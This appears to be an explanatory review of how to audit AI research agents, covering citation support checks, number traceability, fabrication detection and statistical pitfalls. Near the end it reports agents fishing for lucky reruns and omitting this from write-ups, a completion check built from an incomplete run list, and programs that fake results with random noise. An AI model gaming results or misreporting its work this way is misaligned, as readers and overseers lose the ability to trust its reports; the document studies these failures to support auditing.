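An AI agent answering a question about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines wrote that efficacy against symptomatic covid-19 had stayed at about 91%, and cited a PubMed number. The number belongs to a real article, but the article is an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) found this citation in an audit of biomedical research agents. The efficacy figure was roughly correct and the agent named the right trial in its text, but the PubMed number was wrong. A program that checks whether the number exists would have passed it.

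A link to a page on the right topic is only slightly better evidence, because search tools select pages by topic. Many of them convert the query and every document into lists of numbers and return the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. Rasheed and colleagues note that a search for "treatment X reduces symptom Y" therefore returns papers that mention both X and Y, whether they report that the treatment works, that it fails, or something else entirely. An agent that looks for a source after writing a sentence will usually find one that looks right.

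### The support check

To find wrong-source citations, someone has to compare each claim with its source. The check has four steps:

1. Split the report into single claims.
2. Pair each claim with its citations.
3. Fetch each source and find the passage that bears on the claim.
4. Decide whether the passage supports the claim, supports part of it, contradicts it or does neither.

Splitting sentences into claims matters because a sentence such as "code review cuts defects and speeds up releases" makes two claims, and a source may support only one. Many checkers split reports only into sentences, which software can do more reliably than splitting them into claims. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) splits reports this way and gives the whole sentence the verdict of its worst part.

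Pairing claims with sources is hard because agents often put one link at the end of several sentences. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) assigns such a link to every uncited sentence before it in the passage. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to decide which citations belong to each sentence. If an agent meant a link only for the last of three sentences, the first method still tests all three against it, and the first two will probably fail.

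Some pages will have disappeared or will block the checker. *CompareDR* (2026) instructs its judge that failing to obtain a source does not mean the source contradicts the claim, and provides a separate verdict for insufficient material. Hirsch and colleagues avoid the problem by using the copies of pages in the agent's log. This also lets the checker read the same text as the agent, but an outside auditor rarely has that log.

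Checkers also define full and partial support differently. In *CompareDR*, a source that supports one component of a claim gives only partial support. The judge that Hirsch and colleagues use can call a statement fully supported when the documents support "most information" in it. Onweller and colleagues allow only pass or fail, and a claim fails if the source contradicts it, omits it or leaves the judge uncertain. The three could therefore give the same citation three different verdicts.

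A failed check seldom means that the source contradicts the claim. In *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026), the lowest rate at which an agent's statements contradicted their cited sources was 2.9%, and the paper describes 6.9% as high.

*ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a misread source. OpenAI's deep research agent wrote that "Kulkarni et al. (2025)" and others had introduced a method of training models to write database queries, in which the model receives a reward of 1 if its query returns the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The linked paper does describe a reward scheme for this task, but Kulkarni is not one of its authors. Kulkarni had written a related paper, which the agent did not cite. Li and colleagues suspect that the agent had seen similar material in training and wrongly attached Kulkarni's contribution to the paper it linked. A judge that checks only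 whether the page is relevant would pass this citation, while one that checks each claim in the sentence separately would find that the paper at least addresses the method but does not support the claim about who introduced it.

### Citation precision and recall

Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim beside them. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) credits the claim-level versions of both to ALCE, a 2023 benchmark by Gao and colleagues.

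Suppose an agent writes a paragraph with five claims and cites five invented sources, A to E:

| Claim | Citations | What the sources contain |
|---|---|---|
| Code review finds defects before release | A | A supports the claim |
| One company's defects fell by about half after it adopted reviews | A, B | A supports the claim; B is about hiring |
| Reviews make code easier to maintain | C | C reports only that developers think so |
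| Most large software companies require reviews | None | |
| Finding a defect in review costs less than fixing it after release | D, E | D gives the first cost and E the second |

The citations fully support the first, second and last claims, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. The paragraph has six citations, counting A twice. Four of them help to support their claim (A, A, D and E), so precision is 4/6, or 67%.

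A checker that tests each citation separately and requires it to support the whole claim would reject D and E. Recall would fall to 2/5 (40%) and precision to 2/6 (33%). A checker that accepts partial support would pass C, giving 80% recall and 83% precision. Published scores are therefore comparable only if the checkers use the same rules.

An agent can also raise its scores without doing better research. Dropping the third and fourth claims would bring recall to 100%, and deleting citations B and C from the original paragraph would bring precision to 100%.

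*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) found that, on average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences written by the AI search engines of the time, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. In July 2025, Li and colleagues found that 79% of the cited statements from OpenAI's deep research agent matched their sources, as did 73% of those from Google's. They checked uncited statements separately by having other models look them up on the web, and the models judged 96% of OpenAI's and 92% of Google's correct. A missing citation makes a claim harder to check, but it is weak evidence that the claim is false.

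### Fourteen models and three measures

Onweller and colleagues ran 14 models as research agents on questions from a set of 130. For every citation, a program tested whether the link worked, and an LLM judged whether the page was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the facts in the claim.

| Measure | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Link works | 81% (Llama 4 Maverick) | 100% (GPT-5.4 and Pixtral Large) |
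| Page is relevant | 61% (Llama 4 Maverick) | 96% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Facts have support | 24% (OSS-120B) | 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) |

GPT-5.4 shows how far apart the measures can be. Its links failed only once in 2,159 tests and 94% of the pages were relevant, but only 48% of its citations passed the fact check. A reader who clicked a few links and skimmed the pages would have found nothing wrong. (Newer models have since replaced the leading ones in this test.)

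The exact fact-check scores are less certain than the gap between the measures. Onweller and colleagues adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but do not report how often it agreed with people. For the relevance test, the judge read only 5,000 characters of each page. Onweller and colleagues do not report whether the fact check had the same limit. If it did, some claims failed because their support was further down the page, and the true scores are higher.

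The study then varied how many tool calls, such as searches and page fetches, two of the models could make. The share of citations that passed the fact check fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The average drop from 2 calls to 150 was 42 percentage points. The percentages of working links and relevant pages both stayed above 92% throughout, so a reader could not have used either to tell that the reports were getting worse.

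Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, since a model that has read more pages has more facts to mix up. That is plausible, but an agent that searches more may also write more specific claims, which are harder to support, and the experiment did not hold the claims fixed. The results by search depth also come without counts, so the 79% for GPT-5.4 at two tool calls could be as few as 11 citations out of 14. The decline for both models is reasonable evidence that more searching does not fix citations, but it does not show that agents should search less, because a report based on two tool calls may leave out most of what the reader needs.

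### What an existence audit would have passed

Jeong asked research agents biomedical questions that nobody has answered yet, so they had no answer key to copy sources from. Three agents, running on GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, produced 4,863 citations. Only about 35 (0.7%) had an identifier that did not exist. Jeong's first count was more than ten times too high because it treated records as missing when busy databases temporarily rejected requests.

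GLM-5.1 then acted as judge and compared each claim with the title and abstract of the cited record. Claude Opus 4.7, from a different developer, repeated the work:

| Agent's model | Citations judged | Wrong source (GLM-5.1 as judge) | Wrong source (Opus as judge) | Partly supported (GLM-5.1 as judge) | Supported (GLM-5.1 as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 56.7% | 64.9% | 39.2% | 4.1% |
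| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 20.2% | 13.0% | 49.9% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 13.1% | 7.6% | 45.8% | 41.2% |
| All | 4,649 | 15.9% | 10.6% | 46.7% | 37.4% |

Auditors who checked only whether the cited papers exist would have passed about 993 of every 1,000 citations and rated the agents excellent. Between 105 and 158 of those 993 cite a paper that does not support the claim, which is at least 15 times the number of fabricated citations.

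The two judges disagree much more about full support than about wrong sources. GLM-5.1 rated 47% of citations "partly supported" and 37% fully supported, while Opus rated 28% partly supported and about 61% fully supported. An auditor therefore has no reliable estimate of how often these agents cite properly.

A person without medical training also judged 50 citations, chosen to include many that the models had flagged or disagreed about. This reader marked 6 as wrong sources, compared with 18 for GLM-5.1 and 11 for Opus. Both models had flagged five of the reader's six, so those five do appear to be wrong sources. For the citations that only the models flagged, either the models are too strict or the reader accepted papers because they were on the right topic. Jeong leaves this open until medical experts have judged the same citations.

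An auditor can't find these errors by focusing on answers that look poorly researched. Jeong found no detectable link between having a wrong-source citation and failing a separate test of whether the answer backed its claims with real evidence. Comparing an agent's citations with a model-written reference answer would not help either, because about 74% of the sources in Jeong's reference answers did not support the claim, though nearly all of them existed.

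### Where errors enter a multi-agent pipeline

Hirsch and colleagues studied three open-source systems in which several agents pass text to one another: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the final report.

Hirsch and colleagues tested each agent against only the material it had received. They counted four kinds of error:

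- **Hallucination:** the material does not fully support the sentence.
- **Uncited input reliance:** the sentence depends on material that had no citation.
- **Uncited output:** the material had a citation, but the agent dropped it.
- **Insufficient citations:** the agent kept some of the necessary citations and lost others.

They also took unsupported sentences from the final reports and traced them backward through the system to the agent responsible. For AI-Q, on 20 questions, the two methods give very different pictures:

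| Stage | Outputs with an error | Share of final-report errors traced to this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher, extracts from one page | 3.8% | None |
| Searcher, summary of several pages | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |

The researcher makes more than twice as many errors per sentence as the orchestrator but gets far less of the blame, partly because much of what it writes never reaches the report. The tracing rule also contributes, because it starts at the final report and stops at the first agent with an error. If the researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the orchestrator takes all the blame. The 84.7% is therefore the share of bad sentences in which the last agent made a mistake of its own, and fixing that agent's mistakes would not necessarily fix those sentences.

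In AI-Q, 70% of the orchestrator's mistakes involved citations, but the facts themselves were in its notes. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the internal codes of its agents' notes, which mean nothing to a reader. TrajectoryKit runs on a much smaller model. Hallucinations made up 95% of its final errors, and it often attached an invented statistic to a real source. Citation recall was 59% for AI-Q, 29% for MS-Agent and 7% for TrajectoryKit.

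Hirsch and colleagues tried two repairs on AI-Q. One replaced the researchers' notes with extracts from the cited pages. The other added a sentence telling the orchestrator not to use information "which is not backed by citations". On 50 questions, each change raised recall from about 65% to 70%. Precision rose from 88% to 94% with the extracts and to 91% with the instruction. Scores for overall report quality barely changed. The standard errors on recall are three to four points, so a five-point gain could be chance, but both repairs are simple enough to be worth trying.

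The tracing depends on an LLM judge, which matched human annotators' final labels on 76% of 50 sentences (a kappa of 0.62). That is good enough to show which stage needs attention, but the 84.7% figure is approximate.

### Abstracts, joint support and second-hand sources

A judge that reads only an abstract can reject a good citation because the evidence is elsewhere in the paper, or accept a bad one because the abstract omits a limitation. When Jeong had 149 citations judged against full texts, 16.1% were still wrong sources, so reading only abstracts probably does not explain the main result. An eye study is the wrong source for a vaccine claim whether the judge reads the abstract or the full text. Distinguishing full from partial support probably depends more on details that abstracts omit.

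Checking a citation against the full text can also make an agent look more careful than it was, since agents often cite documents they have not opened. If an agent guesses from a snippet and the paper happens to support the claim, the citation passes. That claim is sound, but the agent's next guess may be wrong.

Support can also be spread over several sources. One of AI-Q's researcher agents wrote that PwC's US firm would invest $1 billion in AI over three years, or roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income. The cited press release supports the investment but not the percentage, which came from a LinkedIn post and another PwC article that the agent had read but not cited. With the missing links added, the claim would pass a check against all the sources together, but every link would still fail if checked separately.

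A judge that considers sources together may infer a connection that none of them states. For example, if one page reports that a database is fast and another that a bank uses it, a lenient judge might accept the claim that the bank chose the database for its speed. To prevent this, *CompareDR* lets sources jointly support a claim but forbids the judge to infer missing premises.

An agent that relies on a second-hand source but cites the original without reading it may cite a page that does not support the claim. In one AI-Q run, a search tool's summary included the claim that a new US Space Force office would put its tracking data into joint databases, which was not in any of the pages the tool had summarised. A researcher agent repeated the claim with links to those pages instead of the summary, and the orchestrator put the claim and the links in the report, so the reader never saw the summary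 the claim came from.

An error is harder to catch when the cited source supports the claim but is itself wrong. If a news story exaggerates a study and the agent cites the story, the claim matches its source and passes the check. In *Wiki Live Challenge*, an agent running on GPT-4.1 contradicted its own sources least often of all the systems but contradicted Wikipedia's reviewed articles most often, in 25% of cases, possibly because it accurately repeated unreliable pages. For a claim about what a study found, an auditor should therefore check the study, even if the agent cited something else.

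### Contrary evidence left out

Suppose ten studies have tested whether code review reduces defects. Six found that it does, and four found that it does harm. An agent reads four of the favourable studies, describes each one accurately and reports that all the evidence shows a benefit. Its citation precision and recall are both 100%. If a favourable study scores 1 and an unfavourable one −1, the average is 0.2 across all ten studies but 1 across the four the agent read.

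*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the order of studies affects which ones a model reads. It gave two models the same studies on 200 questions from systematic reviews, with supporting studies first in one run and opposing studies first in another. The models searched for four rounds. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average score of the studies they read differed by 0.24 between the two orders.

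Early results also influenced later searches. In a test with a public research agent, paired runs began with the same query but differently ranked results. By the fourth search, 64% of the pairs had different queries and 75% had chosen a different sequence of documents. An agent that reads a favourable study first may then search for similar ones.

Xiao and colleagues propose a statistical correction that predicts the stance of every available document, then adjusts the average using the documents the agent read, with extra weight for those it was unlikely to choose. With the public agent, this reduced the average error from 0.57 to 0.23. But the predictions alone, which ignore what the agent read, had an error of 0.24, so nearly all of the gain came from considering the whole collection. The method also needs a fixed collection of documents and a record of how likely the agent was to select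 each one, and an auditor of a commercial agent that searches the open web has neither.

In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best agent found 21% of the papers that experts had cited on the same topics, and the best score in a later test of newer agents was 25%. Missing papers do not bias a report if they resemble the ones the agent found, but an auditor who checks only the agent's citations can't tell whether they do.

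Agents can accept a false conclusion even after finding evidence against it. *DRNOISE* (2026) added one plausible document with a false conclusion to the material available to agents. Many agents adopted that conclusion on tasks they had previously solved, in some cases after retrieving the evidence that refuted it.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, gave eight models the abstracts directly, with no search step. The models tended to understate disagreement. They classified 35% of the real conflicts as differences that the study conditions could explain, and 30% of the explainable differences as no conflict at all. For real conflicts, the models' conclusions matched the human reviewers' choice in only 4% to 34% of cases, even when the models were given the type of conflict.

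That last result is less serious than it looks. In 69% of the failures that Zhang and colleagues diagnosed, the model did not commit to one main conclusion. The benchmark counts this as an error because its reviewers kept only questions where one side had clearly better support. When the evidence is less clear, a reviewer using GRADE would often lower the certainty rating because of inconsistency, and a cautious answer would be correct.

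*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared agents' conclusions with Cochrane reviews. Depending on the agent and the test, 55% to 75% of the conclusions from three deep research agents contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. The agents may have omitted studies, misread them, or relied on poor ones.

An auditor who suspects an omission has to search the literature again without relying on the report's bibliography. This is slow and difficult even for specialists. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level researchers to verify claims in reports on their own fields, including hidden test claims with known answers. Without AI help, the researchers judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

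## Numbers that are misattributed or too precise

An agent can cite the right paper and still take the wrong number from it. Many agents now also run their own experiments, and the numbers from those come from logs or results files that most readers never see.

Suppose an agent tests a cache on a web server and reports that it "cuts response times by 31%". Any of four faults could lie behind that sentence:

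| Fault | What the agent's files contain | What an auditor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never produced the number | No result for the cache | Ask for the run |
| The number belongs elsewhere | 31% is the result for a different server | Find out which run produced 31% |
| The number has lost its interval or conditions | A 31% reduction, with an interval from 2% to 52%, measured at night when traffic was light | Read the whole entry |
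| The agent picked its best result | Ten runs with an average reduction of 12%, the best of which reached 31% | Count all the runs |

Searching the files for "31%" finds the number in every case but the first.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

The most detailed evidence on the first two faults comes from *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which benchmarks AI-written research. Nine agents each received 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. For each problem, the agent was given a scientific paper, its code and data, and a follow-up idea from one of the paper's authors, and had to run the experiments and write a new paper.

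An LLM judge failed 114 of the 135 papers on integrity. A second judge was more lenient on a sample of them, so the exact total depends on the judge. In 85 papers, the first judge found numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. It found hard-coded results (values typed into a program and presented as computed) in only 2.

Many of the failures look like poor record-keeping. One agent, running on Claude Fable 5, left four planned experiments out of the script that launched the runs. It then built its completion check from that script's list, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete.

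Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, went through these papers number by number. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by comparing each one with the agent's result files:

| Label | Meaning | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | The files give this value for the quantity the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value appears only for a different experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
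| Not found | Nothing in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, such as a threshold, or an extraction error | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) appear somewhere in the agent's files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate the share at 81% after correcting for how they drew the sample. One paper gave 0.045 as the error of its proposed method, but in the files 0.045 was a standard deviation from a different run. Another reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its own method, but that value belonged to the baseline the method was meant to beat. The other six numbers may not be invented either, since an agent can compute a value without saving it or quote one from the literature.

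The four-in-five figure is weaker evidence of misattribution than it looks, because the files contain so many numbers. In a separate test, Alfaqeeh and colleagues shifted 1,351 reported numbers by seven units in the last digit, and 88% of the altered values still matched something in the files. If agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers and the same share matched by chance, about 47 would have looked like wrong-source numbers, which is exactly the count in the table. (The altered values stay close to real results, so they may match more often than inventions would.)

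The individual cases are better evidence. A reported fidelity that matches the baseline's is probably a mix-up. But one paper reported a multiplier of 1.57 for the extra operations in a quantum circuit, and the matching entry was the time a step took, so that match is probably a coincidence. *Beyond fabrication* says there were a few such coincidences but does not count them, so the share of misattributed numbers remains uncertain.

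Finding a number in the files is weak evidence that it is correct. A search for the value alone accepted 95% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 87% in the other.

### A checker that looks at the label

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also tests whether the matching entry describes the right thing. It uses fixed rules and no language model:

1. **Match.** Take each number in the paper that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. Find every entry in the result files that rounds to it. Ignore code and anything the agent wrote for people to read.
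2. **Score.** Compare the words around the number in the paper with the words that label each entry.
3. **Compare with decoys.** Repeat the first two steps for up to ten nearby values that the paper does not report. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
4. **Decide.** Certify the number if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's. Send everything else to a person.

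If C is the set of words around the number and E is the set of words in the entry's label, the score is:

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

Suppose the sentence has 12 relevant words and the label has 4. If they share two words, there are 14 different words in all, and the score is 2 / (√14 × √12) ≈ 0.15, which is high enough. If they share only one, the score is about 0.07, which is too low.

The decoys control for chance matches. When a file contains many similar results with similar labels, almost any value would match one of them well, so a good match for the reported value is weak evidence.

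In one paper, the checker looked up an entropy of 0.8749 bits and found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". The match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the checker certified the number. In another paper, the value 0.1000 appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored only 0.11. The checker left that number for human review, and a person labeled it "wrong source".

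Of the 85 numbers the checker certified across all the labelled claims, 78 were traceable (92%, 95% interval 84% to 97%). On papers kept back for a final test, the figure was 27 of 29. The rules for this setting were fixed before anyone labelled a number, which makes the result more credible. Two annotators agreed closely on 48 of the labels (a kappa of 0.89), although both belong to the research team. A certificate means only that the number came from the run the paper describes, which may still have been a bad experiment.

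### "Not verified" does not mean "false"

The checker is accurate because it certifies so few numbers. Its coverage is 23%, so in a paper with 100 numbers it would leave 77 uncertified. In the final test, an estimated 57% of the uncertified numbers were traceable, or about 44 of those 77. An auditor who deleted all 77 would therefore lose 44 traceable numbers along with the 33 unsupported ones. The loss would have been worse on the earlier papers, where 72% of the uncertified numbers were traceable.

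Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. Thirteen fell just short of the required score, typically because one sentence reported several results. Six were in dense tables where the decoys matched equally well. For the other 18, a different entry, often a log line, scored higher. None of these reasons suggests that the agent did anything wrong.

A language model can help with the numbers the checker doesn't accept. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same passages and candidate entries as the human annotators, accepted 95% of the traceable numbers. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. On claims not used for tuning, the model and the checker accepted the same 52 numbers, 51 of which were traceable. It seems sensible to let the checker accept what it can and have the model sort the rest for a person to review.

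The checker is less suitable for ranking agents. Over 99 papers, it certified an average of 76% of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra and 63% from GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% from each of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to how traceable the agents' numbers are, because in the labelled sample the checker found about half of the traceable numbers both for Sol and for the other agents. The sampling alone could have produced that similarity, since about 40% of the sampled numbers came from the certified group regardless of its real size. A checker that found only half of Sol's traceable numbers would also have been unlikely to certify 63% of all its numbers. Part of the gap is probably due to some agents labelling their result files more clearly.

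### Running the code

A number can match its log perfectly and still be meaningless if the program that wrote the log did not do what the paper describes. Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, present a system that checks the program too. A coding agent lists every numerical result and figure in a paper, reads the code and stored logs for contradictions, runs the code if reading does not settle the matter, and assigns a verdict. Applied to 6,978 claims from 144 AI-generated papers, it gave these results:

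| Verdict | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code or a fresh run supports the claim | 50.0% |
| Unverifiable | The code is missing or does not settle the question | 28.8% |
| Experiment fabrication | The program does not do what the paper describes | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The reported value differs from the real output | 3.0% |
| Data fabrication | The program uses different data from those the paper names | 1.4% |

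"Fabrication" here covers any mismatch, including unintentional ones caused by bugs. Of the 206 result fabrications, 86% conflicted with logs the agent already had. One paper reported a difference of about 10 percentage points, but its results file recorded 2.2.

Experiment fabrication is the category that tracing cannot catch. One paper reported a success rate of 85.5% ± 4.5, but its program had produced the result by adding random noise to 0.85. The checker in *Beyond fabrication* could have certified that output if the program had saved it under a clear label.

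Human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications that FabScore flagged in 30 papers. The experts could see its verdicts and explanations, which may have made them more inclined to agree, and they did not search for fabrications it had missed, of which there were probably many. When Chen and colleagues ran the system on the same papers with a different coding agent, experts confirmed 270 fabrications. If both versions divided the papers into claims in the same way, the first missed at least 128, and the reported overall fabrication rate of 21.2% is too low.

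The rate also varies between systems, from 0.4% of claims for FARS, the newest, to 53.6% for MLR-Agent. Simulated or hard-coded values account for about 7% of all claims in these papers, whereas *Into the Unknown* found hard-coded results in 2 of 135 papers. Newer agents may have largely stopped hard-coding results, though the tasks and judges were different.

Reading the paper alone is a poor substitute for either method. FabScore found 1,027 fabricated claims at a 2025 conference for AI-written papers, where AI reviewers had raised concerns about only 142 of them.

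### Taking results from published trials

When an agent relies on other people's experiments, it has to copy the results correctly. For an outcome such as death, *AutoForest* (2026), a system for pooling medical studies, extracts the number of deaths and the number of patients in each group. For a measurement such as blood pressure, it needs each group's mean, standard deviation and size. Copying errors can reverse a conclusion. If 12 of 100 treated patients and 20 of 100 untreated patients died, swapping the groups turns a 40% reduction in deaths into a 67% increase.

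Models from 2024 were unreliable at extracting numbers from trials. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, tested three of them on sepsis trials and found that they extracted between 28% and 81% of outcome values without error. Most of the errors were omissions, and at most a tenth were made-up values. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, also found that models left out key information when tested on 58 randomised trials.

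Later models do better. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) tested the two models on eight studies of repeat knee surgery in young people. Both models were fully correct on 96 of 112 outcome fields (86%), and both were wrong on only 2. In *Automating data extraction in meta-research*, five models reached 80% to 91% accuracy on 43 psychology papers and did best on items they could copy word for word.

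Language models find numbers more reliably than they link them to the right context. In *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, Tan and D'Souza (2026) tested two models on 52 papers from five fields. The models' F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.70 for sample sizes but 0.21 when they had to link two variables to the right statistical method. In the hardest tasks, 22% of the wrong answers joined a real pair of variables to the wrong method, effect size or condition.

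Tan and D'Souza report an F1 of 0.00 for complete records with effect sizes, which is hard to believe. They also report a recall of 0.32 to 0.45 on the same task, and both figures can be right only if almost everything the models produced was wrong. The input, about 20,000 tokens (word fragments) for ten or so papers, also seems too short. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps the study, comparison, outcome and time point attached to each number throughout, and it scored 0.86 for complete results. The tests are not comparable, but the difference suggests that better software can prevent much of the problem.

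There seems to be little direct evidence on whether agents keep intervals, units and baselines when they restate an effect, and the existing evidence is not encouraging. In Tan and D'Souza's study, the score for identifying variables fell from 0.44 to 0.25 when the models also had to give the scale and unit. Vivekanantha and colleagues counted an answer as only partly correct if it left out a standard deviation or range, and for 8 of the 112 outcome fields both models' answers were partly correct.

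*Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) shows that extracted data can produce nearly the right estimate with the wrong interval. Six models extracted data from studies of growing two crops together, and the researchers repeated the original analysis with each model's data. The human data gave an effect of 0.290, with an interval from 0.166 to 0.413. The closest model's data gave 0.295, but the interval included zero. Comparing only the estimates would have missed this problem. Automatic pipelines can do better, and in one of the reviews in *LUMEN* (2026) the pooled results came within 1% of the published values.

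### Statcheck and GRIM

Some errors are visible from the arithmetic of a paper, without its data or code. Psychologists have used two such tests for years.

Statcheck recalculates p-values from the test statistics printed beside them. For example, a z statistic of 1.50 gives a two-sided p-value of 0.13, so a paper that reports 0.03 contains a mistake. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that Nuijten and colleagues (2016) used Statcheck to check about 250,000 p-values and found at least one mismatch in around half of the papers.

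GRIM tests whether a reported mean is possible given the sample size. If 25 people each give a whole-number rating, their total is a whole number, so the mean must be a multiple of 0.04. It can be 3.44 or 3.48 but not 3.47. The same reasoning works for benchmark scores. An agent that attempts each of 70 tasks once can score 60.0% (42 solved) or 61.4% (43 solved) but not 61.0%.

However, an auditor has to know the study's design to apply GRIM. A success rate of 61.0% is impossible in a single run of those 70 tasks, but three runs make 210 attempts, and 128 successes would give 61.0%. GRIM also rules out fewer values as samples grow. With 100 or more whole-number ratings, every mean with two decimal places is possible.

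Neither test shows where a number came from, so a real result from the wrong experiment will usually pass both. Only 2.9% of the 206 result fabrications that FabScore found were mathematically impossible.

Checking a paper's totals against its own tables is still worthwhile. Vivekanantha and colleagues recommend using two models together because at least one was fully correct in 365 of 384 fields (95%). But adding up the fields in their tables gives 339 (88%), whether by category of agreement or by the six groups of fields.

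### What "40.0% fewer failures" hides

Suppose an agent compares two versions of a program. The new one fails in 12 of 100 runs and the old one in 20 of 100. The risk ratio is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60, and the agent reports "40.0% fewer failures".

If the runs are independent, the usual 95% interval comes from the logarithm of the ratio:

standard error = √(1/12 − 1/100 + 1/20 − 1/100) ≈ 0.337

interval = exp(ln 0.60 ± 1.96 × 0.337) ≈ 0.31 to 1.16

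The data are compatible with anything from 69% fewer failures to 16% more. A GRADE reviewer asking whether the new version helps at all would rate this evidence down for imprecision.

The ".0" is meaningless because one more failure of the new version would have changed the reduction from 40% to 35%. The agent would need about 60 million runs of each version to measure the reduction to a tenth of a percentage point.

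The 40% figure also leaves out the baseline. The new version had 8 fewer failures per 100 runs, with an interval from 18 fewer to 2 more. If the old version had failed only once in 10,000 runs, a 40% reduction would avoid 4 failures in 100,000, and few teams would switch for that. The sentence "The new version failed 12 times in 100 runs and the old one 20 times, which could be chance" is barely longer and includes both the baseline and the uncertainty.

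### Best results and small samples

Small studies exaggerate effects when people report only the results that look convincing. Suppose the old program again fails 20 times in 100 runs, and the new one truly reduces failures by 20%. The interval will exclude "no difference" only if the new version happens to fail nine times or fewer in 100 runs, a reduction of at least 55%. If only such results are published, every one will report at least 2.75 times the true benefit. With 1,000 runs of each version and 200 failures of the old one, a 17% reduction would be enough, so a study that measured the true 20% reduction could still be reported.

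Picking the best of several versions has a similar effect. If ten equally good programs each have a 50% chance of solving any given task in a set of 100, the top scorer will solve about 58 on average, so it will look about eight points better than it is.

In evaluations of coding agents, reported gains may not hold up on new tasks or repeated runs. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), three modified agents came out ahead in small initial tests. On new tasks their gains were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points, and none passed the confirmation test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on a software benchmark and found that a score based on one run per task can vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run is used, so a reported gain of two or three points may be noise. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026)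 estimates that telling its agents apart on a single task would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Its agents had tuned their work on one year's data, and their gains shrank by two thirds on data from a later year.

Agents sometimes exploit this noise knowingly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training a model. Both repeated almost identical training runs, which gave them more chances of getting a high score by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. The test covered only one task and two models, but it shows that checking a number's provenance is not always enough. The best of many runs is a real result from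 the right experiment, so an auditor also needs to know how many runs there were.

Agents also misread their own results. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined records of agents trying to speed up language model training and improve chip designs. Of the results that the agents took to be improvements, only 16% in the training task and 29% in the chip task beat the best result so far. In the chip task, 20% of the results that they read as no improvement were real improvements, so their readings were not much better than guesses. The agents built later experiments on 91% of the supposed improvements in the training task and 52% in the chip task.

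## Certainty and quality labels that the evidence does not warrant

An agent can cite a real source, report its content and numbers accurately, and still call weak evidence "strong". This mistake is harder to catch than a false reference or a wrong number, because someone has to decide what the label should have been. Most measurements of this error come from medicine, because experts there have already rated thousands of trials and reviews.

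### How an unearned label arises

In the invented study of code review, suppose Smith describes the work as "a rigorous large-scale evaluation". An agent that turns this into "strong evidence" has only repeated Smith's own opinion of the study. Another agent might infer quality from the journal, or from the word "experiment" in the title. A third might rate the study from its abstract, which leaves out how Smith chose the teams. An agent might also correctly label the evidence "low certainty" but then write that code review "cuts defects", when low certainty calls for "may cut defects".

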